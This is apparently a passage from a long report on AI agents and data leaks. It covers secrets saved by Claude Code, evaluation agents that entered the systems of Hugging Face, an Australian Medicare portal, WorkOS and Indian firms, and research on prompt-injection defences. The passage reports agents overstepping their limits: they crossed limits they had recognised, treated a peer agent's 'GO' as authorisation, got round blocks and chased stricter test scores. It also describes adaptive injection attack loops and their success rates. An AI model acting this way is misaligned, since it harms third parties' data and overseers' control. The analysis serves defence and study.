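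A larger set of cases involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It asks for permission before running a command, and the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the whole command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder. A developer who later publishes the folder on GitHub may publish the password too.

According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found such settings files in 103,617 public projects. It identified 2,539 real secrets in 1,994 of those projects, about 1.9%. The secrets included a database company's administrator key and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Apiiro counted exposed secrets, so its figures do not show how many were stolen.

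In this case, the passwords were stored through the approval step, which limits what agents do in many of the earlier cases. Claude Code tries to keep the settings file out of published projects, but this protection applies to the developer's own computer and is not copied with the project. *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, said developers had created the files and added them to their projects by hand. He also said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent such leaks.

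Apiiro found that Claude had helped make the change that included the file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects. The agent was therefore often involved when a warning would have helped, though the finding does not show who decided to include the file. Security scanners are also likely to miss these passwords. Cybernews explains that scanners look for familiar key formats and long random strings, and a password typed into a command can look like any other word.

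## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory about AI agents that had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. AI developers had been running research and evaluations on the open internet, and the agents went beyond their assigned tasks. They read business records that included personal data and confidential material. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* reports that none of the affected organisations noticed. Each incident was discovered only when the developer carried out an internal review and told CERT-In.

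In most of the earlier cases, a person or organisation had chosen to connect an AI system to the data that leaked. The Indian organisations had no connector to remove or approval setting to change, and the people named in their records had even less say in any decision about AI.

### What CERT-In disclosed

The agents entered the systems using passwords, keys and connection settings that organisations had left exposed in public code, application settings and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. Aryan adds in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that agents rediscovered the same exposed credential and reused it in separate operations. An organisation that does not notice the first intrusion has no reason to change the credential, so the next agent can use it too.

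CERT-In did not identify the organisations, developers or models, or say how many organisations and records were involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. An unnamed senior government official later told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of the affected organisations were in IT and financial services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the newspaper.

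One of these organisations was an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for an American company. The American company had supplied information for the research, and the agents went on from there to the Indian firm's systems. Nothing in the official's account suggests that the Indian firm had agreed to take part. In a second case, agents read another company's passwords, which it had stored as plain text.

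The official said the damage was relatively limited because the developers had alerted the government in time. That may be right, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing how many records the agents read. iAfrica points out that CERT-In also did not say whether the agents changed anything.

### Four other cases

OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, have each published reports on the first case in the table. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) summarises a bulletin from WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers. The start date for Anthropic's tests comes from Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report.

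| Case (2026) | Task | Data reached | Who noticed | Delay before disclosure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal test of hacking skill | Five customer datasets, search metadata and service credentials | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own agents | 5 days until Hugging Face's notice, 10 until OpenAI's | Who owned most of the accounts that agents used on other services |
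| Medicare statistics portal, Australia, June | Research on public medical spending | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | OpenAI, in August | 84 days until OpenAI told the government, 98 until the public knew | Everything the agent did on the portal |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed 30 July | Cybersecurity tests | Systems at three companies | Anthropic; the companies had not noticed | Three to four months for the earliest tests | Which data the models read, which iAfrica does not specify |
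| WorkOS, October | A researcher's cybersecurity benchmark | Business contacts, sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations | A WorkOS employee, five days after the first access | 8 days until WorkOS began telling customers, 12 until it gave the cause | Which model ran the agent, and how many customers it affected |

At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's later findings that all five datasets appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, and that the only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches.

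The agents could have taken far more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they gained administrator access to several groups of servers and collected credentials for databases, messaging and code. Some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an earlier post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had used accounts belonging to four people or organisations on four other services, two of them only to read data.

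The intrusion affected even customers whose data the agents did not access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material, so the staff had to use an openly available model on the company's own machines.

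The Medicare case involved much less sensitive data. The portal held statistics for researchers, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that its agent reached patient records. Besides reading data, the agent wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The government has since closed the portal and moved its data. OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian government sites, but Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared normal and involved only public information.

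The table dates the Medicare access to 18 June. Other reports also place it in June, but National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July, which would shorten both delays by 30 days.

Based on what has been disclosed, WorkOS held the most personal material of the four. Some of its support messages included email addresses of its customers' users, who may never have heard of WorkOS. The researcher said they had deleted all the data and had not shared it. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which supports the claim that this agent took the data. However, those logs do not record what later happened to the copies.

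Only Hugging Face and WorkOS detected the intrusions on their own, and in both cases the agents had been very active. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and a WorkOS employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system after the agent had retrieved records in bulk. An agent that reads a few files with a valid password leaves much less evidence of an intrusion.

The known cases are probably an undercount, because nobody will report an incident if neither the victim nor the agent's operator checks their logs. OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review that it began partly because of Hugging Face. The researcher in the WorkOS case came forward only after the company announced a breach.

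### Exceeding a task and deliberate attack

As far as is known, nobody told the agents in these cases to enter the victims' systems. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only the targets in the test. In a deliberate attack, by contrast, a person chooses the victims or sets a goal that requires breaking into somebody's system.

CERT-In's advisory distinguishes the incidents that developers disclosed from criminal attacks. The agency found criminals using freely available AI hacking tools to attack Indian companies for money. The time from first access to final damage had fallen from days to a few hours, and companies that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

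The same software can be used for security testing and for real attacks. The WorkOS researcher was using ARTEX, an open-source tool whose agents plan and carry out an attack once an operator gives them a goal. Its author published it on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes how a group linked to China used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key decisions. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine of them. In another case, reported by Microsoft, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for leaked credentials to stealing data.

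A breach reported to Spain's data protection agency is harder to classify. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Townsend calls the case a potential milestone for autonomous cyberattacks, which suggests an attacker was involved. But it is unclear who directed the agent or what they asked it to do, so the case is weak evidence about either kind of incident.

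A victim usually cannot tell from its own records where an intruding agent came from. Hugging Face first described its intruder as an attacker using an unknown model, and learned only days later that the intrusion was part of a test at another company. WorkOS had already told its customers about a data breach when a researcher explained the agent's origin. In both cases, the agent had already taken data by the time the operator explained the intrusion.

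The operator's intentions do affect what happens to data after it is taken. A criminal can sell stolen contact details or use them to deceive people, while a researcher has good reason to delete them. OpenAI's agents were looking only for test answers in Hugging Face's systems, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is some reassurance for Hugging Face's customers, but only because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

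### Weak security, or agents that exceed their authority

ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* roughly treats these incidents as ordinary security failures that software now finds more quickly. It attributes Anthropic's case to a "miscommunication" that gave models internet access, and advises businesses to check their settings repeatedly. According to iAfrica, Anthropic's models then got into the three companies' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

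CERT-In likewise traced all the incidents it saw to conventional lapses. WorkOS listed four lapses of its own: anyone on the internet could reach its sales tool, the tool accepted a predictable password meant for development, it did not limit how quickly a user could request records, and staff took days to detect the access. WorkOS concluded that proper controls would have reduced the damage or prevented the incident.

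Weak security helps explain how the agents reached the data, but not why they tried to. Leaving a password in public code does not give anyone permission to use it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent on the Medicare portal met blocks that were "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and found a way around them. Its task was to research health spending, which did not require entering a restricted system. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, including credentials its users had exposed, but the agents also exploited flaws that were unknown at the time and that the company could not have been expected to fix.

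OpenAI's report contains the most direct evidence that agents can recognise a limit and still cross it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but might produce a solution. Another objected to running code on the company's systems, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on their shared message board. It treated the message as authorisation, although the agent that posted it had no authority to give any. Other agents read similar messages and refused to take part.

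A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts. Still, the pattern resembles the refund test by the Singapore and Korea institutes, in which an agent correctly identified private information and then sent it to the customer.

Difficult tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had:

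(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. They kept going because they had read online about a stricter version of the scoring and were trying to satisfy it. Much of the intrusion therefore did nothing to improve their test results.

Training may have encouraged this persistence. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and that the training rewarded some of this behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) as of security.

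However, whether models respect limits depends heavily on how a company runs them. In OpenAI's later tests, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Neither protection was in place during the evaluation.

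A hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. If, for illustration, 10% of unprotected runs ended with a compromise, the protected rate would be 0.1%, or ten in every 10,000. A developer running agents at this scale would still need to stop those ten compromised runs from reaching anyone else's systems.

Supervision at OpenAI also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Most of what is known about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI, because the company asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

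Both readings are partly right. Basic security would probably have stopped the WorkOS agent, while the Medicare and Hugging Face cases are better evidence that agents exceed their authority. The Indian cases could support either reading, since CERT-In has not published what the agents' tasks allowed them to do.

Which explanation is right affects who should act. If weak security is the whole explanation, thousands of organisations each have to find their own exposed passwords, and each protects only itself by doing so. A developer can protect all of them from its test agents by blocking those agents from the internet. CERT-In recommends that organisations replace exposed credentials and keep logs for at least 180 days. It recommends that developers enforce limits in the network instead of relying on instructions to the model, stop an agent automatically if it touches a third party's system,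 and give an independent person the power to shut it down.

### Who must tell the victims

Breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report its loss. They were not written for cases where only the party whose software caused the breach knows about it.

Indian organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. Under CERT-In's 2022 directions, which set this limit, the six hours also start when someone else tells the organisation about an incident. None of the affected organisations had noticed anything, so the six hours could not start until a developer or CERT-In contacted them.

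Reporting a breach to CERT-In also does not inform the people whose data is in the records. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to tell them, but under the government's original timetable, published in November 2025, that duty would not take effect until May 2027.

European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A contractor that holds data for another company must tell that company about the breach. In the Spanish case, the duty to report would fall on whoever was responsible for the data, regardless of who sent the agent.

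Every US state has its own breach law. Many of these laws cover a name only when it appears together with something like a Social Security or bank account number, so they may not cover a list of business contacts. WorkOS may also have had duties under its contracts or European law. It began notifying customers three days after it noticed the breach.

Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to notify people when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. No personal information appears to have leaked from the Medicare portal, so this requirement probably did not apply. The government complained that OpenAI took too long to notify it. OpenAI learned of the access in August and gave notice on 10 September, in an email that National Herald says went to a department's generic address. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took another five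 days to report the matter to the national cybersecurity centre. Information Age's later article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays within the government too.

CERT-In called the developers' disclosures voluntary, and it now recommends that developers promptly notify the agency and any organisation whose real systems an agent touches. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but it limits that term to grave harm, such as injury or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It is unclear whether reading some business records would qualify, and a report to a regulator may never reach the victim.

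Voluntary disclosure can discourage developers from looking closely for such cases, because a company that reviews its logs and reports what it finds may face an investigation it might have avoided by not checking. National Herald reports that OpenAI has announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing these cases, but OpenAI would still decide what to disclose about itself.

### Who may be liable

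An AI agent is not a legal person, so any liability falls on the people and companies involved with it. Criminal law is hard to apply in these cases because it usually depends on what a person intended.

Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a program by the graduate student Robert Morris that spread across the internet in 1988. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain unauthorised access, but not that he meant to cause damage. The comparison is weaker on intent to gain access, because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, inadequately, to keep its agents inside a test.

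Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The country's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Prosecutors would need evidence about OpenAI's staff, because an agent's written reasoning would not by itself show what the staff intended.

Compensation may be easier to obtain than a conviction under India's Information Technology Act. Section 43 lets an owner claim damages from anyone who accesses a computer without permission, while a conviction for the same conduct requires dishonesty or fraud. The Act also covers conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. A court would still have to decide whether a developer "accesses" a system when its agent does so against the developer's wishes.

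In many countries, a victim could instead argue that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care and caused foreseeable harm. The warning signs at OpenAI in May would help such a claim because they suggest that the company could have foreseen the danger. The victim would also have to prove a loss, and Hugging Face could point to the cost of rebuilding its servers. The Australian government would have a harder time proving a loss from statistics that Marles said had since become public.

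Victims that neglected their own security may face claims too. WorkOS's list of missing controls is useful to other companies, but WorkOS's customers could cite it as evidence that the company failed to protect their data.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the spread of responsibility across developers and users a "many hands problem", and argue that legal duties based on providers' disclosures do not solve it. The WorkOS case involved at least four parties: ARTEX's author, the supplier of the language model, the researcher who ran the agent, and WorkOS. The researcher had the most direct control, but a person working alone may not be able to pay for a breach affecting many companies. ARTEX's author published the tool for lawful testing and had no part in setting up this test.

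Getting evidence is another obstacle for victims. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* notes that about ten days passed between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery that its own test was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. It could reconstruct much of what happened partly because it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server. Most victims would have to ask the developer for such records, and the developer may be the company they want to sue.

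People whose details another organisation happened to hold are in the weakest position. For example, someone whose email address appeared in a WorkOS support message may have had a contract only with one of WorkOS's customers. To claim compensation, they would first have to learn of the breach from that customer, then show that the exposure had harmed them.

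## Two defences: trained resistance and limits on data flow

Developers can protect an agent from hostile text in two main ways. They can train its model to ignore such text, or they can surround the model with software that limits where data can go even if an attacker fools the model. If more capable models are also much harder to fool, training might eventually make the software limits unnecessary.

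### Results in the newest system cards

In 2026, developers reported large gains against prompt injection in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that resistance to injected text from third parties rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on the company's own test, which means the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

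Attackers can usually try more than once, so the table shows how often they succeeded on the first attempt and within a larger number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

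| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
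| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable. With safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts was still 57.1%, yet the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. How well a model resists attacks therefore depends heavily on what it is doing.

If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would almost always be enough:

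1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The actual figure was 63%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. A result of zero also doesn't rule out future successful attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent random trials, even a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time.

More capable models are not automatically more resistant to prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, against which attacks succeeded in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts. Training aimed at prompt injection probably matters more. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful injections so the model can learn to resist them.

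OpenAI's test of Astra also uses GPT-Red, so the model had already been trained against a similar attacker. A stricter test would use an attacker kept out of training, just as OpenAI kept out half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. The 99.79% is an average over single queries, so it does not measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded after Anthropic added improved safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

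Developers also publish very different amounts of evidence. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI reported one score for connectors, and Google reported no injection tests for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer could not have used these results to rank the three companies' products.

### What happens when attackers adapt

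Many tests replay a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is misleading because a real attacker will study a defence and change tactics. The researchers, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

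Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed some text, tried it on the protected model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. This defeated several kinds of defence:

- Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting marks off parts of the text with special symbols. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
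- MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of injection. Its success rate for attackers rose from 2% to 96%.
- PIGuard, a separate model that screens text for attacks, did better than three similar detectors but still let 71% through.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

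More than 500 people also took part in an online contest. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario in the set.

These rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who emails a stranger's agent gets much less feedback, but can often rehearse on their own account first, as Radware's researchers could with ShadowLeak. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

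The study came out before Opus 5 and Astra, so it does not show that the defences of either one fail. It even gives a reason to take the newer results seriously, because in earlier work on image recognition, the only training that produced meaningful resistance used new attacks generated while the model was learning. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red is closer to that method than to the training on fixed data sets that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

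*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight more recent models with new attacks written by another model for each run. The attacker had up to five tries and learned from its failures. It succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers treat these rates as upper bounds because they used a weaker model to select the scenarios and counted partial successes. Many attacks exploited vague requests. For instance, if a user asked the agent to email "the account owner", a planted note could supply a false address.

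### Agents too weak to finish an attack

An agent may start to follow an attacker's instructions but fail to carry them out. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit and scored these two stages separately. Attacks at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers called this "security by incompetence".

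The design of the test explains some of the difference. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that the user's tasks in WASP take only one or two steps, while some of the attacker's goals require many steps across several pages. An agent that struggles with long tasks would therefore fail to complete some attacks even if it tried to carry them out.

That protection disappears as agents improve. Suppose an older agent starts to follow 80% of attacks but finishes only one in ten, and a newer agent follows just 10% but finishes nine in ten:

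0.80 × 0.10 = 8%

0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

These invented numbers show how an eightfold gain in resistance can leave slightly more completed attacks than before. If the newer agent's rate were 0.2% instead of 10%, it would be much safer. Whether capability reduces risk therefore depends on how quickly resistance improves compared with skill.

A more capable agent may fail less often, but each failure can do more damage because the agent is better at finding data and getting around obstacles. People also have reason to give a more reliable agent more accounts and less supervision, which could increase the loss from each failure.

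### Limiting where data can go

Software outside the model can block some data transfers whatever the model decides. The simplest version is a list of servers that the agent may contact. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran 480 tests in which an agent summarised a web page whose hidden description asked for private data. The agent sent data out in about 89% of runs, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Defences written into the model's instructions helped little, while restricting the servers it could contact helped much more. The 89% figure is weak evidence about leading products because the tests used only one small model, but a network block does not depend on the model's skill.

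A list of approved destinations must not include a server that passes data on to others, the mistake that made EchoLeak possible. Such a list is also of little use for an agent that has to email new people, so that agent's software needs to track which data it is sending and why.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind whose name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", tracks data flow. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and act without seeing untrusted material, and another to read that material without access to tools. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line, connects the two. This resembles the fix for SQL injection, in which programmers send commands and values to a database separately.

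Suppose a user asks an agent to send a corrected invoice to the address in a client's latest letter. The process would work like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts an address, finds the invoice and emails it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. The reading model looks through the letter and returns an address. If the letter also contains an order to search the mailbox, nothing happens, because this model cannot call a search tool and the program contains no such step.
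4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. It records that the address came from the letter, and that only the firm and the client may read the invoice.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter gives a policy the name of the tool, the recipient, the attachment and their labels. The policy allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a fraudster wrote the letter and put their own address in it. The planning model has made no mistake, and the program still does what the user asked. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the plan but does not stop an attacker from changing a value that the plan uses. The labels deal with that problem. A firm might have a policy that invoices may go only to an address typed by the user or listed for that client in the customer database. The fraudster's address came from a letter, so the interpreter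 would block the email.

The policy would also block a genuine client who had just changed address, because the labels would be the same. The user would then have to confirm the new address, perhaps by telephone. If clients could edit their own database entries through a web form, the firm would have to decide whether to trust the database.

CaMeL controls where data goes and which actions untrusted text can influence, but it cannot verify whether a value is true. If the letter gave a false amount and the policy checked only recipients, the wrong amount could still end up in the invoice.

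### CaMeL's results and the tasks it makes harder

Google DeepMind's researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use tools and encounter text planted to divert them. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and a defence that limits which tools an agent can use.

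CaMeL gives up some usefulness in tasks where outside text is supposed to direct the agent. The planning model can easily write a program for "find the invoice and send it to this person". It has more trouble with "do what my colleague asks in her email", because it cannot read the email that determines the steps. An ordinary agent would read the email and act on it, but anyone who can imitate the colleague could then control the agent.

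*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. These improvements would help security without requiring the model to recognise attacks.

### Policies and approvals

Somebody has to write the policies, which in CaMeL are small pieces of Python code that the interpreter runs when the agent tries to use a tool. A company may want different rules for different recipients on each route by which data could leave, and the agent with a calendar in the earlier example had up to 20 such routes. Rules that are too loose let data out, and employees will ask for exceptions or use another assistant if the rules are too strict.

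Users can set some limits themselves by giving specific instructions, such as telling an agent to update only a description. In Dingeto and Leeney's tests, two kinds of attack tried to make agents go beyond clear limits like this one, and succeeded at most 2% of the time against any model. Being specific takes little effort, but a user cannot foresee every way an agent might misread a request.

When a policy does not settle whether to allow an action, the software can ask a person. A user who sees such requests all day may start approving them without reading, the problem researchers raised about Claude for Chrome. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent that tries to complete its work with fewer approvals. On WASP, it blocked every attack, needed no human approval and completed more tasks than a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential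 action.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that agents could complete the original WASP task, posting a fixed comment on a GitLab issue, without reading the description that held the attack. The paper introduces a harder version in which the right comment depends on that description. PRUDENTIA's results on the original tasks therefore do not show how many approvals it would need when the agent has to read and use a stranger's text.

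### GapLeak: missing information and a website's form

Both defences mainly target text that tries to take control of an agent. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a way to obtain private data without such text. They tested agents on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms.

In the product return, the user gives the agent the item's name, purchase date and reason for return. The shop's form also has a field for something the user did not supply, such as an order number. A person might leave the field blank or decide what to look up. The agent is logged in to the user's account, so it may search the order history and payment pages, and everything it reads stays in its context. The form then describes extra details as helpful to the shop, and the agent fills those in too, sometimes with information about other members of the household.

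Cheong and colleagues report an average "unauthorised disclosure" of about 37% across six main models and three agent programs. This figure averages two scores for the runs that completed the task, one for the user's own data (36.2%) and one for other people's data (38.6%). Each score reflects how much data the agent revealed and how sensitive it was, so the 37% is not the share of runs with a leak.

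The success rates are easier to interpret. Agents completed the task in 41.1% of runs, but only 10.3% of runs were both complete and free of unauthorised disclosure. About three-quarters of the completed runs therefore revealed something they should not have:

(41.1 − 10.3) ÷ 41.1 ≈ 75%

The tasks did not require unauthorised disclosure. With an ordinary form and all the necessary information, agents completed 83.3% of runs and disclosed no unauthorised data. When information was missing in the job application, three of the models instead made up an email address every time, which protected the user's data but ruined the application.

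The researchers then told the agents which sources they could use and to leave other fields blank. Completed runs fell from 52.8% to 29.8% in this part of the study. In two scenarios the instructions greatly reduced disclosure, but some agents became so cautious that they put "N/A" in required fields. The paper's introduction claims that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks under these rules, which does not match its results. They show that 23.3% of all runs were complete and compliant, so the rate among completed runs was:

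(29.8 − 23.3) ÷ 29.8 ≈ 22%

The 77% appears to be the share of all runs that were incomplete, non-compliant, or both, including those in which the agent simply failed.

Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they instructed the agent to follow least privilege but left the private pages accessible. Blocking access to the payment pages would have prevented the agent from reading them, but websites usually give a logged-in user, and therefore the user's agent, access to the whole account.

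The researchers had a second model compare each field of the form with the information the user had supplied and clear any optional field that went beyond it. Asking the user to approve the finished form would come late, because the agent would already have read the private pages and the user would see a form that looked complete. In tests with three models, the second model's check reduced the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2% and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%, without reducing the number of completed tasks. The check did not clear required fields, where GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details.

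A system like CaMeL could help here, but only with the right policy. The payment history comes from the user's own account, so a rule that checks only whether a value's source is trustworthy would let it through. Someone would also have to specify in advance that the shop's returns form may not receive that history.

### Successors and evidence of use

Researchers spent much of 2026 extending CaMeL to other kinds of agent. *CaMeLoT* adds formal rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies the design to groups of agents that pass work to one another, where one agent's output may carry an attacker's text to the next. Costello exploited this kind of arrangement at ServiceNow.

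Web agents are harder to protect because they often have to look at a page before they know what to do next. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* proposes hiding a page's untrusted parts from the agent. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) applies the planning approach to web agents.

There is no clear public evidence that any widely used assistant runs on CaMeL or one of its successors. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft developed FIDES, which also tracks the flow of information to prevent injection, but does not name a product that uses it. Suppliers use narrower limits, such as the rule on web addresses that OpenAI added to ChatGPT after ShadowLeak. This kind of rule is much easier to add to an existing product than a new architecture with a policy for every tool. However, it covers only one way of sending data, and the ZombieAgent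 attack got around it.

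## The provider's own use of the data: advertising at Meta and OpenAI

The defences in the previous section are designed to keep data from reaching outsiders. They do not stop the provider, which receives the data whenever the assistant works as intended, from using it for other purposes. Advertising is the clearest example, because a company can use a conversation to choose ads without showing that conversation to anyone.

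Most public knowledge of this practice comes from the companies' own policies and announcements. A policy may permit more than the company does today, and outsiders can rarely check how it actually uses the data.

### Meta: chats shape ads, and browsing shapes chats

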